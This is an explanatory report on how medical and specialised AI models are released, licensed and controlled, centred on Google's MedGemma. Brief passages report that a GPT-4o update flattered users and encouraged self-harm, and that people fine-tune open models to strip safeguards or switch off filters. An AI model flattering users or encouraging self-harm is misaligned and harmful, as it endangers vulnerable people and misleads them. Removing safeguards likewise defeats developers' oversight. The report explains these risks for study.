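# How developers release medical and other specialised generative AI models, and how the public uses them

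## What developers publish and control when they release a model

Generative AI models are computer programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and then produce text, images, code or other material on request. Most people know them through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These chatbots use general-purpose models, which developers build for many tasks, so the same model can draft a letter and answer questions about a blood test. Developers train, adapt or package domain-specific models for a single field, such as medicine, biology or law.

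A developer that releases a medical or other specialised model usually states its intended use, meaning what the model is for and who should use it. The term also has a legal meaning, and the regulation of medical devices depends on it. People may still use the model in other ways, and the developer's options for responding depend largely on how it released the model and what it put in writing at the time.

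### Models, products and applications

Strictly speaking, a model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which together turn an input into an output. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller of the two downloadable models has 20.9 billion parameters and takes up 12.8 gibibytes, about as much as a few films. Before people can use a model, somebody has to run it on a computer and give them a way to type to it.

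A product is the model plus everything a company adds to it. ChatGPT, for example, consists of a model, a website and apps, user accounts, standing instructions that the user never sees, filters, and a store of past conversations. OpenAI runs all of this and can change any part of it.

A third-party application is a product that another company builds on a model it rents from the developer, such as a symptom checker offered under the company's own name. That company chooses the audience, writes the standing instructions and designs the interface. The developer still runs the model, but mainly sees the requests that the application sends.

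Some applications run inside the developer's own product. GPTs, for example, are customised versions of ChatGPT that users build and share. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make the builder of a GPT solely responsible for its instructions and content and for the output based on them. The terms let OpenAI remove any GPT at any time, for any reason and without notice. OpenAI may also review or remove outside apps that connect to ChatGPT, but it accepts no obligation to do so.

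### Forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks the ways of releasing a model from fully closed to fully open. More openness makes outside research and auditing easier but risks harder to control. Most medical and other specialised models fit one of five positions on that gradient.

| Form of release | What the developer can monitor | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
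|---|---|---|---|
| Kept internal | All use, since only its own staff have access | Everything | Everything |
| Offered in a product | Accounts and conversations, within its privacy policy | Model, instructions, filters and screen, for all users at once | An account, a feature or the whole product |
| Offered through a programming interface (API) | Requests that customers' software sends | The model and the checks on its own servers, but not the customer's application | A customer's access |
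| Gated weights | Who asked for the files and who received them | The terms and files for later downloads | Permission to download, but not copies already made |
| Open weights | Download counts and modified versions that people post publicly | Later versions, which users may ignore | The official download page, but not copies already made |

A developer that keeps a model internal has full control over it, but no outsider can check the developer's claims about it. Solaiman's examples from early 2023 were Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher, which the public knew only through what the companies chose to show.

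A developer that hosts a model can correct a mistake after release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its hosted models, but restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could do nothing similar with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its downloadable models, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

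An API is a channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers. The developer can inspect that traffic. OpenAI's agreement with business customers, for example, lets it use their content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. According to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company used to review applications before launch. In October 2022 it stopped making customers wait for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register applications, turning instead to monitoring for violations. Since November 20, 2026, intermediaries that give others direct access to the models have again needed prior approval, but companies that only build a feature on a model have not.

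A developer can also withdraw a model from one channel and keep it available through another. In October 2025, after US Senator Marsha Blackburn said Google's Gemma model had invented news stories about her, Google removed it from AI Studio, a website for software developers, but kept it available through the API. VentureBeat's *Developers beware* quotes Google's explanation that it had never meant Gemma as a consumer tool and that non-developers had been asking it factual questions. AI Studio already required users to attest that they were developers, but this evidently hadn't kept other people out.

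Gated weights are model files that people can download only after submitting a request form. According to Meta's *Hugging Face* guide, a person who wants the company's Llama models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face must give personal details, accept a licence and wait up to a few days for a review. In a forum post titled *Gated Models*, a host of Stanford's Shah Lab models describes medical models whose form also asks for such things as valid ethics training, and complains that the site offers no way to tell rejected applicants what they got wrong. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a model's publisher can reject an accepted user at any time, which prevents further downloads but doesn't remove copies the user already has. Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloadable models because people with permission can pass the files on, though it still makes access harder.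 Hosting a model first doesn't always keep its weights private either. In 2022, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered the model on its own servers.

Open weights are free for anyone to download, run and modify. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, Abioye and colleagues, 2025) explains that the definition of open source published by the Open Source Initiative in October 2024 also requires the full training code and detailed information about the training data. People who are allowed to download a model may still be unable to use it, a distinction that *Beyond Release* (2025) draws between release and access. For example, the larger gpt-oss model needs a specialised processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the smaller one runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

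Once people have downloaded a model's files, the developer can see little of how they use them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists some substitutes for direct monitoring, such as studying abuse of comparable hosted systems and tracking modified versions that people post in public. None of these shows the developer as much as hosting the model would. A company that hosts a model can also roll out a fix to everyone, whereas the publisher of open weights cannot guarantee that anyone will install one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers can therefore move from closed to open in stages, as OpenAI did with four successively larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months in 2019, but they cannot take back files that people already have.

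### Where developers write down the intended use

The best-known document is the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- or two-page record to accompany every released model. Their template has a section for intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses, modelled on the warning labels on food and toys. They intended the card for engineers, buyers, policymakers and people affected by a model's output.

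Many developers adopted model cards, but *MetaGAI* (2026) cites an analysis of a large number of cards in which the sections on testing and limitations were often missing or incomplete. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licences and service terms rarely refer to them. When a card lists a use as "out of scope", the developer is advising users against it but not obliging them to avoid it.

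A system card covers a model together with the safeguards that the developer runs around it. OpenAI explains in the gpt-oss document that it chose the name "model card" because other people would build systems with the model and decide for themselves how to keep them safe. System cards and model cards have much the same readers and place equally few obligations on them.

Developers release weights with licences written for the people who download them and those people's lawyers. Some licences, such as the widely used Apache 2.0, permit any use. Others, such as Meta's licence for Llama 2, list forbidden uses. Google wrote its own terms for MedGemma, its downloadable medical model. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with a separate usage policy.

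A usage policy lists what a developer's users and customers may not do. The developer makes it binding by including it in a licence or terms of service. Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers in early 2024 and found 127 distinct prohibitions. Eight of the 30 developers restricted medical advice, while 26 restricted misinformation.

Service terms are the contract for hosted products and APIs. People accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) by using the service, which includes agreeing that output is not a substitute for professional advice. Additional terms for particular features and uses, including a clause on medical use, override the main agreement where they conflict.

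Developers write marketing pages for prospective customers, which is where they have most reason to be enthusiastic. These pages place no duty on users, although regulators may treat them as evidence of what a product is for. Even a technical document can contain both enthusiasm and caution. In the gpt-oss card, OpenAI reports that the larger model nearly matches o3, one of its best hosted models at the time, on a test of realistic health conversations, and hopes that the release will make "health intelligence" more widely accessible. In the next sentence, it warns that the models are "not intended for the diagnosis or treatment of disease," so readers could reach different conclusions about what the models are for.

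### Safeguards by contract and safeguards by design

Licences, usage policies and service terms are contractual safeguards. They work on people who have agreed to them and have reason to fear the consequences of a breach. Technical safeguards, or guardrails, act on the model or on its inputs and outputs, regardless of what the user has agreed to.

Contractual restrictions have weak legal foundations. A licence normally rests on copyright, and Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that copyright covers model weights at all. They argue that the terms bind, at most, those who deal with the company, not someone who obtains the output later. When they wrote, developers had suspended accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach. Klyman found that open-model developers prohibited more uses on average than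 closed-model developers (24.5 against 20), and suggests as one reason that a prohibition has little downside when nobody can enforce it.

The terms still have some use. Klyman expects companies to comply because they dislike legal risk, and notes that most users have no wish to do what the policies forbid. He doubts that the policies much change how the average person behaves. This difference between companies and individuals matters a good deal in medicine, where a hospital, unlike a worried patient, will have a lawyer read the licence.

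Some technical safeguards operate outside the model. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists automated classifiers, blocklists, user reports and human review. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, a detection typically leads to a warning or a blocked reply, and in rare cases to a ban. Solaiman adds request limits and fixed replies prepared for high-risk questions. All of these safeguards depend on somebody running them. A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, but Casper and colleagues observe that anyone who holds the model can trivially switch them off.

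Developers build other safeguards into the weights by removing dangerous material from the training data or training the model to refuse certain requests. Anyone who downloads the weights gets these safeguards too, but they are vulnerable to fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

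Changing a usage policy changes the rules for users but does not by itself change the model's answers. On October 29, 2025, OpenAI reworded its usage policies to bar users from seeking tailored medical or legal advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". CTV News presented this as a change in the chatbot in an article titled *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice*. OpenAI replied that its terms were not new and that ChatGPT would continue to help people understand health information.

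### One question about chest pain

Suppose a 55-year-old man has felt tightness in his chest since dinner. He describes it to a chatbot and asks whether he can wait until morning to get medical help.

If he uses a hosted chatbot such as ChatGPT, he has already accepted the service terms, probably without reading them. His message goes to the company's servers, where automated systems may check it for policy breaches. They are unlikely to find any, because OpenAI's current rule on licensed advice applies to people who build or offer tools that advise others, and he is only asking about himself. The answer depends more on the company's instructions for its product and on what the model learned in training, such as urging emergency care when someone describes certain symptoms. The company can also add a fixed warning on the screen. If the answer is bad, he can report it, and the company can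 investigate and change the model or its instructions for everyone who asks the same thing the next day.

When a third party builds a symptom checker, it writes the instructions and the on-screen warnings. The model's developer still shapes the answers through training, and its server checks may still apply, but it does not control how the application presents those answers.

When someone runs gpt-oss-20b on their own laptop with the network off, the effects of OpenAI's training remain, along with any instructions built into the program that runs the model. The licence, the usage policy and the statement about diagnosis and treatment also remain, but on web pages the user may never have opened. The user no longer has the server checks or the reporting button, and OpenAI can't fix that copy overnight. OpenAI warns in the model card that developers and businesses will have to rebuild such protections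 themselves in some settings, but an individual user is unlikely to do so. If the user downloaded a copy that a stranger had fine-tuned, even the trained behaviour may no longer be what OpenAI tested.

He does gain some privacy, because no company receives his question. Klyman lists close surveillance of users among the drawbacks of enforcing a usage policy. OpenAI gives privacy, along with cost, as a reason open models could matter for health care around the world.

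## MedGemma: a downloadable medical model that its users must validate

Google distributes its MedGemma family of medical models as downloadable files and sets out what people may do with them in a model card, a licence and a prohibited use policy. Google uses much of that text to make whoever downloads the files responsible for finding out whether MedGemma works well enough for their purpose.

### What Google released

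According to Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, the company made the first MedGemma models by training Gemma 3, its general-purpose open model, on medical text and images. On May 20, 2025, it released a model with 4 billion parameters (4B) that accepts text and images, and one with 27 billion (27B) that accepts only text. It released a 27B version that also accepts images on July 9.

The models that read images have two parts. An image encoder turns each picture into 256 tokens, the small units the model also uses for text. Google trained this encoder on chest X-rays, skin photographs, pictures of the back of the eye and microscope images of tissue. A language model then takes the image tokens and the user's question and writes an answer, such as a draft report. It can take in about 128,000 tokens at once and outputs only text, up to 8,192 tokens.

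MedGemma 1.5 followed in January 2026, only in the 4B size. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) lists its new inputs as CT and MRI scans (which consist of many slices), whole microscope slides, and series of chest X-rays from different dates. It is also better at extracting values from laboratory reports. Google released the current generation, MedGemma 2, on December 3, 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) offers it to developers for building "clinical tools for servers or offline devices". *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 26B size for hospital servers and a smaller one for phones, tablets and laptops. MedGemma 2 can also write database queries that retrieve a patient's history, and code that calculates clinical scores.

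Google published the first-generation MedGemma models' scores alongside those of the Gemma 3 models they were built from. The table shows a selection, in percent correct.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA: four-option medical exam questions | 50.7 | 64.4 | 74.9 | 85.3 |
| EyePACS: grading diabetic eye disease from photographs | 14.4 | 64.9 | 20.3 | 75.3 |
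| MedXpertQA: hard questions with text and images | 16.4 | 18.8 | 22.0 | 26.8 |
| EHRQA: questions about artificial patient records | 70.9 | 67.6 | 84.2 | 90.5 |

The biggest gain is on eye photographs, but Google's training data included photographs from the same source, which probably helped. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gains over Gemma 3 on tasks outside the training, of 2.6 to 10% on questions about medical images and 15.5 to 18.1% on classifying chest X-ray findings. The 4B model got worse at questions about patient records, but Google corrected this in MedGemma 1.5, which scores 90% on the same test.

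MedGemma's scores on medical exam questions have kept rising. MedGemma 2's small model gets 82.3% on MedQA, against 69.1% for its predecessor, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026). Accuracy on scans is lower. On Google's internal test of disease-related findings in CT images, MedGemma 1.5 was right 61% of the time, three percentage points more than MedGemma 1. No hospital could use a model with that accuracy without further work, and Google doesn't claim that one could.

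### What Google says the model is for

In the MedGemma 1 card, Google describes the model as a "starting point" for developers in health care and the life sciences. Google makes these developers responsible for adapting the model, and does not intend anyone to use it without "appropriate validation, adaptation and/or making meaningful modification". Validation here means testing the model on data that resemble the setting where people will use it. The "and/or" allows someone to test the model and then use it unchanged. On an overview page titled *MedGemma*, Google says careful prompting may be enough for some purposes, but asks for the same level of validation as after any other adaptation.

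Google also states in the card that it does not intend the outputs to "directly inform clinical diagnosis, patient management decisions, treatment recommendations" or any other direct use in clinical practice. It asks developers to treat every output as preliminary and verify it independently.

The overview page is more encouraging. It warns that MedGemma "isn't yet clinical-grade" at reading images, but suggests adapting it for interviewing patients, triage and clinical decision support, all of which affect how doctors treat people. The two documents are compatible if the warning applies to the model as downloaded and the suggestions apply to a product that somebody has adapted and tested. Google probably means this, but it sets no standard for how good the test results must be before an adapted model is fit for these uses.

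Interviewing patients is also an odd suggestion because an interview is a conversation, and Google states that it has neither evaluated nor optimised MedGemma 1 for exchanges of more than one turn. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 model card* repeats that warning. Google also cautions that MedGemma 1 may be more sensitive than Gemma 3 to the wording of a prompt, so a developer who rewords the instructions after testing may need to test again.

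Near the top of the MedGemma 1 card, well before these limitations, Google prints sample code for developers to copy. One example loads a chest X-ray, gives the model the standing instruction "You are an expert radiologist" and asks it to describe the image. Developers often assign roles like this to get the right vocabulary and style, and the example doesn't ask for a diagnosis. But running it is the quickest way to try the model, and it involves no validation or adaptation. Someone who replaces the sample image with their own X-ray will get a fluent answer from a model told to act as a specialist. Golden and Mahvar's announcement of MedGemma 1.5 handled this better by printing sample outputs next to a radiologist's comments on their quality.

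### Safety tests

Google's staff also tried to provoke harmful answers from the first models. They tested four categories: child safety; content such as harassment, violence and hate speech; bias and stereotyping; and general medical harms, including the quality of medical information. People outside the development team ran separate tests to inform the release decision, and kept their prompts secret from the developers so that nobody could train the models to pass.

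Google ran all the tests without safety filters, which is the right choice because people will run the model without them. The company reports few policy violations and acknowledges that the prompts were mainly in English.

In the results, Google reports "safe levels of performance" for child safety, content safety and bias, but gives no separate result for general medical harms, the category that matters most in a medical model. A hospital therefore cannot learn from the card how often the model gave dangerous medical information. The same passage mentions results for audio, which MedGemma 1 cannot take as input, so Google may have copied the text from another model's card and forgotten to add the medical category.

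### The licence, clause by clause

MedGemma is part of Google's Health AI Developer Foundations programme, and anyone who uses the model accepts the *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024). The terms apply to the model "regardless of the source that you obtained it from". They also cover modified versions of MedGemma and other models trained on its outputs to perform similarly.

Anyone who shares MedGemma must put Google's use restrictions into an enforceable agreement with the recipient, provide a copy of the terms and mark any files they have changed. Sharing includes offering the model over the internet, so a company has the same basic duties whether it sends hospitals the files or keeps them on its own server and sells access.

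**Regulatory authorisation.** Anyone who shares the model must also seek authorisation from the health regulator "when applicable". This condition may not apply to a hospital that builds a tool only for its own wards, because the hospital doesn't share it with a third party. But the terms also forbid illegal use, and the hospital would still need any authorisation the law requires.

Google forbids any use of MedGemma that could lead a health regulator to regard Google as the "manufacturer" of a medical device. Manufacturers carry most of the legal duties for a device's safety, and Google wants these to rest with the firm that builds the product. It is hard for a firm to be sure it complies, because compliance depends on what a regulator could conclude about Google, and Google's own advertising might influence that. A firm can at best present itself clearly as the maker and state the product's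 intended use itself. It must not suggest that Google endorses the product.

Google may end the agreement if the user breaches it, or if Google reasonably determines that a regulator may treat Google as the manufacturer in connection with that user's product. The user must then delete every copy of the model, including its own modified versions. A firm could therefore lose a model it had spent years adapting, even if it had complied with the agreement.

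**Indemnity.** The user must defend Google, and cover its costs, in legal claims and regulatory proceedings that arise from the user's breach of the terms or from an injury caused by the use of MedGemma. This duty continues after the agreement ends. If a patient sued Google over a misread scan, the firm that built the scan-reading tool would have to pay for Google's defence to the extent that the claim arose from the firm's use of the model. Google supplies MedGemma "as is" and excludes its own liability as far as the law allows.

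The terms incorporate Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). It bars the unlicensed practice of medicine, misleading claims of expertise in sensitive areas such as health, and automated decisions in fields that affect people's rights or well-being, including health care. Google placed the ban on automated decisions in a list of content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead", so it is unclear whether the ban covers all automated health decisions or only deceptive ones. Yesil (2026), a physician, writes in *MedGemma 2 Brings Tool-Use to Health AI* that the terms "explicitly prohibit autonomous clinical deployment". Neither the terms nor the policy explicitly prohibits it, and the ambiguous clause on automated decisions comes closest.

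The terms also do not ban clinical use in general, so a developer may build a clinical product if it meets the other conditions. Google defines "Clinical Use" as any use in diagnosing or treating patients, including in research studies, but the phrase appears only once more, in the definition of the authorisations a product may need. The agreement also has a clause making it the complete agreement, so the model card's warnings about diagnosis and treatment are apparently not part of it.

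### What a hospital software firm would have to do

A small firm might want to sell hospitals a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports for radiologists to correct. Someone with authority to bind the firm would accept MedGemma's terms. The firm would then fine-tune the model on real reports, because tuning can bring its drafts closer to what radiologists write. In Google's own results, the general-purpose version of MedGemma 4B scored 21.9 on a measure of agreement with radiologists' reports, while a version tuned for chest X-rays scored 30.3. Google attributes the difference to reporting style.

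Next, the firm tests the tool on X-rays that match its customers' patients and machines. Google recommends using data that are not public, because the model may have been trained on public data and would then look better than it is. The firm writes its own statement of intended use, names itself as the manufacturer and applies for authorisation if its market requires it. It marks the files it has changed, gives each hospital a copy of Google's terms and writes the use restrictions into its sales contract. If it installs the model at the hospital, it also adds a notice that Google prescribes. The tool clearly complies with the ban on automated decisions because a radiologist approves every report.

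That would probably satisfy the licence. A careful firm would also buy insurance that covers the indemnity and plan how to replace MedGemma if Google ended the agreement.

The firm could avoid Google's health terms altogether by starting from Gemma 4, the general-purpose model behind MedGemma 2, though device law would still apply to its product. Google DeepMind licenses Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, which has no manufacturer clause. The firm might lose some performance on medical tasks. Faisal reports that the 26B version of MedGemma 2 scores 86.3% on MedAgentBench, a test of medical tasks that require tools, while its Gemma 4 counterpart scores 81.3%. Both scores come from Google.

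### Can Google enforce any of this?

Visitors must log in to Hugging Face and agree to the terms before they can download Google's *medgemma-4b-it*, the general-purpose 4B version of MedGemma. Google immediately grants access to anyone who does so. It says MedGemma is for developers in health care and the life sciences, but nobody checks whether the person requesting access is one.

People can also get MedGemma 1.5 from at least three other Hugging Face accounts, one of which reposted it under a slightly different name. All three kept the model card and the line that names the licence. Another account, which reposted a 27B version, also kept Google's request that users accept the terms before downloading. The request alone does not block downloads, because Hugging Face lets the owner of each copy decide whether to require acceptance.

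Commercial services also offer copies of MedGemma. Featherless AI's *MedGemma 1.5 4B* (2026) lists a copy from another Hugging Face account and labels the licence only as "other". Ollama, which makes software for running models on personal computers, offers MedGemma 1.5 with a description of its abilities and a link to the model card.

These few examples suggest that people who repost MedGemma usually keep some reference to its terms. Google requires more than that, since distributors must supply the agreement itself and bind their users to the restrictions. Readers may also struggle to understand the reference. Toolome's *MedGemma 2*, an entry in a directory of biology software, correctly names the terms and the prohibited use policy but lists permission for commercial use as "Unknown". The directory's editors checked the licence on December 4, 2026, eleven months after Golden and Mahvar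 stated that all models in the programme were free for commercial use.

Google's options for responding to a breach depend on where the copy runs. It can cut off a customer who runs MedGemma on Google's own cloud, and it can ask Hugging Face to remove a reposted copy. The terms also reserve a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but Google cannot remotely disable weights stored on a disconnected laptop. Google would first have to learn of the misuse and identify the user. It could then end the agreement, demand deletion and sue in Santa Clara County, California. If the user had never clicked to accept the terms, Google would also face the doubts that Henderson and Lemley raise about whether copyright protects weights at all.

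Google cannot repair downloaded copies either. The first 4B model lacked a token that marks the end of an image, which slightly worsened its answers about images. Google corrected the files on July 9, 2025, seven weeks after release, but people who had already downloaded the model had to find out about the error and replace their copies themselves.

### Who uses MedGemma

In January 2026, Golden and Mahvar reported "millions of downloads" of MedGemma and hundreds of modified versions. By December, according to Faisal, Google counted more than 10 million downloads and over 1,000 modified versions. The general-purpose 4B version alone had 284,977 downloads in one month in mid-2026. The number of users is probably much smaller, because one team may download the same files many times and many people only want to try a model. The figures also don't measure how many users validated the model.

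Golden and Mahvar describe two uses in more detail. Taiwan's National Health Insurance Administration used MedGemma to extract data from more than 30,000 pathology reports and analysed the condition of patients before lung cancer surgery. The agency hopes the results will inform policy. This use fits the model card well because the agency is studying patients as a group rather than deciding how to treat individuals.

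The other use is closer to patient care. Qmed Asia adapted MedGemma for askCPG, a chat interface to more than 150 Malaysian clinical practice guidelines. According to Golden and Mahvar, the Malaysian health ministry says the interface has made the guidelines more practical for "day-to-day clinical decision support". The ministry also says that the part that reads medical images was well received in pilots. A doctor still decides how to use the answer in treating the patient, which is presumably why Google can present this as a proper use of a model whose outputs should not "directly" inform treatment.

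In two more recent examples from Faisal, Jacaranda Health has fine-tuned MedGemma for a maternal health text service in Tanzania, and the hospital AIIMS New Delhi is adapting it for outpatient triage and for skin screening. Mistakes could matter more here, since a wrong triage decision can delay urgent care.

Neither Faisal nor Golden and Mahvar give error rates or patient outcomes for any of the four uses. The health ministry's praise is about convenience and reception, not accuracy. Golden and Mahvar say that the benchmark results in their announcement do not imply that MedGemma is safe in any particular medical application.

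### The case for leaving validation to users

Privacy is one reason to release a medical model for download. According to heise online's *AI Models for Medicine*, MedGemma 1.5 is small enough to run on computers in a hospital or doctor's office, so patient data need not go through a cloud service. Google also suggests using MedGemma to process private records locally and sending only anonymised requests to a larger hosted model.

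A hospital can also test the exact file it plans to use on its own patients' records, without sending them to anyone. The file then stays the same until the hospital changes it, whereas a company that hosts a model may replace it after the hospital has tested it. Google could not run these tests for every hospital, because it does not have each one's patients, scanners and record systems. In its July 2025 announcement, *MedGemma*, Google Research promised developers "full control over privacy, infrastructure and modifications to the models".

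Poorer health systems could benefit most. Google charges nothing for the weights, and Faisal reports that a compressed version of the smaller MedGemma 2 model needs only 4 to 5 gigabytes and runs on phones without an internet connection. Google ran its speed tests on expensive phones such as the iPhone 17 Pro, but a clinic may still find a phone easier to afford than a server or a subscription.

### The case against

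But those health systems are often the least able to test a model. Google tells developers to use data that represent their own patients' age, sex and condition, as well as their imaging equipment. A university hospital has archived scans and staff who can check the model's answers against the correct ones. A rural clinic with one nurse and a phone probably has neither, so it must trust whoever built the app.

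The builder of that app has more to check with MedGemma 2. Yesil points out that a wrong database query or a miscalculated risk score can do more damage than a poor summary. Even the larger model fails about one task in seven on MedAgentBench, and developers have to find out whether it fails at the tasks their product performs.

Google's published tests are also least informative for the places with the greatest need for them. Google tested the first generation's safety mainly with English prompts, which is of limited help to a health service in Tanzania, where most people speak Swahili. Its test set for AfriMed-QA, a benchmark of medical questions from across Africa, had only 25 questions. MedGemma 4B scored 52%, against 48% for the Gemma 3 model it was based on, a difference of one correct answer.

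There is even less evidence on how well the compressed version for phones works. Faisal reports that Google published its speed on three phones but no accuracy scores. Compression can change a model's answers, so Google's results for the full-size model may not apply. Google could test the compressed version once for everyone, but for now each developer who wants to use it in a clinic without internet access has to test it separately.

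## Other downloadable medical models: licences and warnings

Google could write its own licence for MedGemma because it also owned the model it was built on. Most other developers of downloadable medical models are university groups or smaller companies that build on someone else's general-purpose model, so they control only some of the terms. They usually add a warning about clinical use, but the warning often conflicts with the licence.

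### The Meditron family

Researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, released the first Meditron models in 2023, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. They built them by training Meta's Llama 2 further on medical papers and clinical guidelines. In the model card, they advise against using Meditron in medical applications without extensive adaptation and further testing, including randomised controlled trials in real practice. Google asks MedGemma's users to validate the model but doesn't specify a type of trial. Few hospitals would run a randomised trial of a model they had downloaded for free, so anyone who takes EPFL's warning literally will probably use Meditron only for research.

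Meditron-3, built on Llama 3.1, followed in 2025. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) presented a "fully open" version in *MeditronFO*. They fine-tuned six general-purpose models on the same medical material. The developers of five of these (two sizes of Apertus, two of EuroLLM and one of OLMo 2) had already published their training data, code and weights. The sixth was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which allowed a fairer comparison with MedGemma.

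The earlier Meditron releases consisted mainly of weights. With MeditronFO, the team also published all 533,888 training examples, the instructions and code that produced them, and the output of each step. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote most of the questions and all the answers, working from exam questions, 14,192 clinical guidelines and short patient cases that clinicians had designed to make models fail. Where a question had a known correct answer, gpt-oss got eight attempts, and the team dropped the question if every attempt failed. Four clinicians had rewritten the instructions before gpt-oss used them. One instruction was to avoid "outdated" treatments, which the clinicians narrowed, among other changes, because it could backfire in places with few resources.

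The team also published the results of its quality checks. A clinician reviewed 60 items from an earlier version of the data and rejected 10. After the team changed its process, two AI models still flagged about a tenth of a sample from the final data. These models are unreliable checkers, as they caught only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations. Outsiders such as a hospital or a rival laboratory can find and remove the bad examples in MeditronFO's data and retrain the model. They can't count the mistakes in MedGemma's training data, though there may be as many.

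The best fully open version is less accurate, averaging 54.6% on five medical tests against 63.8% for MedGemma 27B. Four of the six models also became much worse at following instructions, losing 18 to 31 points on a standard test. That could matter to anyone who plans to restrict the model with instructions, such as never to suggest a dose.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues state that the models are "not intended for clinical use" and that they have no evidence about patient outcomes or safety in deployment. But five of the six models have permissive licences, so a company that used one of those five clinically despite the warning would not be breaking its licence.

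### How a licence passes from one model to the next

EPFL's researchers made Meditron by fine-tuning Llama 2, and they had to accept Meta's licence to get the weights. The licence also covers modified versions, including fine-tuned models, however much medical data went into them. When the researchers published Meditron, they therefore had to pass on Meta's terms, though they could add restrictions of their own. A hospital that downloads Meditron accepts the same terms, including Meta's acceptable use policy, which prohibits the unlicensed practice of medicine. If the hospital fine-tunes Meditron and shares the result, the terms also apply to the next user.

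Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, which gives developers who build on them more freedom. The licence mainly requires people who redistribute the files to keep the legal notices. A developer can release a medical version under Apache 2.0 or choose a stricter licence. *MedPsy* (Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues, 2026) describes two medical models that researchers at Tether built from Qwen3, both small enough to run on a phone.

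Medical training had little effect on the licences of the MeditronFO models. All six were trained on the same examples, but the version built on Gemma 3 inherits Google's Gemma terms, while the others have permissive licences. PMC-LLaMA, an older medical model, is restricted to research, as was its base model, the first version of LLaMA. Developers can also set stricter terms than the base licence requires. Vitabile and colleagues list JSL-MedLlama-3-8B as having a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and the sharing of modified versions.

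A model's licence label can also be wrong, or at least incomplete. Alkaeed and colleagues found that HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model, is labelled Apache 2.0 although its developers built it from Llama 3.1, whose licence imposes further conditions on redistribution. Another team then built MedReason-8B from HuatuoGPT-o1 and gave it the same label. Someone who downloads MedReason would have to trace it back through HuatuoGPT-o1 to Llama 3.1 to learn that Meta's terms apply.

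A model can also be subject to the terms of another model that only helped train it, as can happen with MedGemma. The download terms for CONCH, a model for microscope images of tissue, prohibit commercial use of models trained on its outputs. The MeditronFO team avoided this problem by using the Apache-licensed gpt-oss to write its training answers.

Patient data can prevent a release even when the base model's licence would allow it. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (Pradeepkumar, Chen and Sun, 2026) describes CELM, which uses a Qwen3 model to draft reports from recordings of electrical activity in the brain. The researchers trained CELM on 9,922 clinical reports from two Boston hospitals, available only to approved users who sign an agreement. The records no longer identified patients, and the researchers trained only a component that connects Qwen3 to the recordings,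 leaving Qwen3's own weights unchanged. They still withheld the trained model because its weights might have memorised text from the reports. They published the code and plan to offer the weights later under the licence that governs the hospital data.

Other developers have judged this risk differently. Med-BERT and ClinicalBERT are both older models trained on hospital records, but Med-BERT's developers withheld its weights and ClinicalBERT's developers published theirs.

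The table compares eight models. In the access column, "open" means that people can download the weights without a gate.

| Model | Base | Licence | Access | Stated limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-70B | Llama 2 | Llama 2 community licence | Gated | No medical deployment without adaptation and trials |
| Apertus-70B-MeditronFO | Apertus | Permissive | Public release | Not intended for clinical use |
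| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 | Llama 3 licence | Open | Research only; not for patient care |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Llama 3.1 | Labelled Apache 2.0, but Meta's terms also apply | Open | Ethical statement restricts clinical and commercial use |
| Lingshu | Qwen2.5-VL | Open-source | Open | None in the licence |
| MedPsy-4B | Qwen3 | Base model under Apache 2.0 | Public release | Not for autonomous diagnosis or treatment |
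| JSL-MedLlama-3-8B | Llama 3 | Creative Commons, non-commercial | Public release | No commercial use or sharing of modified versions |
| CELM | Qwen3 | Code only, under the MIT licence | Weights withheld | Research only |

A model's licence carries over to modified versions, but a requirement to request access doesn't automatically do so. People must request access to download Llama, for example, but anyone can download OpenBioLLM, a modified version of Llama, without asking.

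### How open the "open" models are

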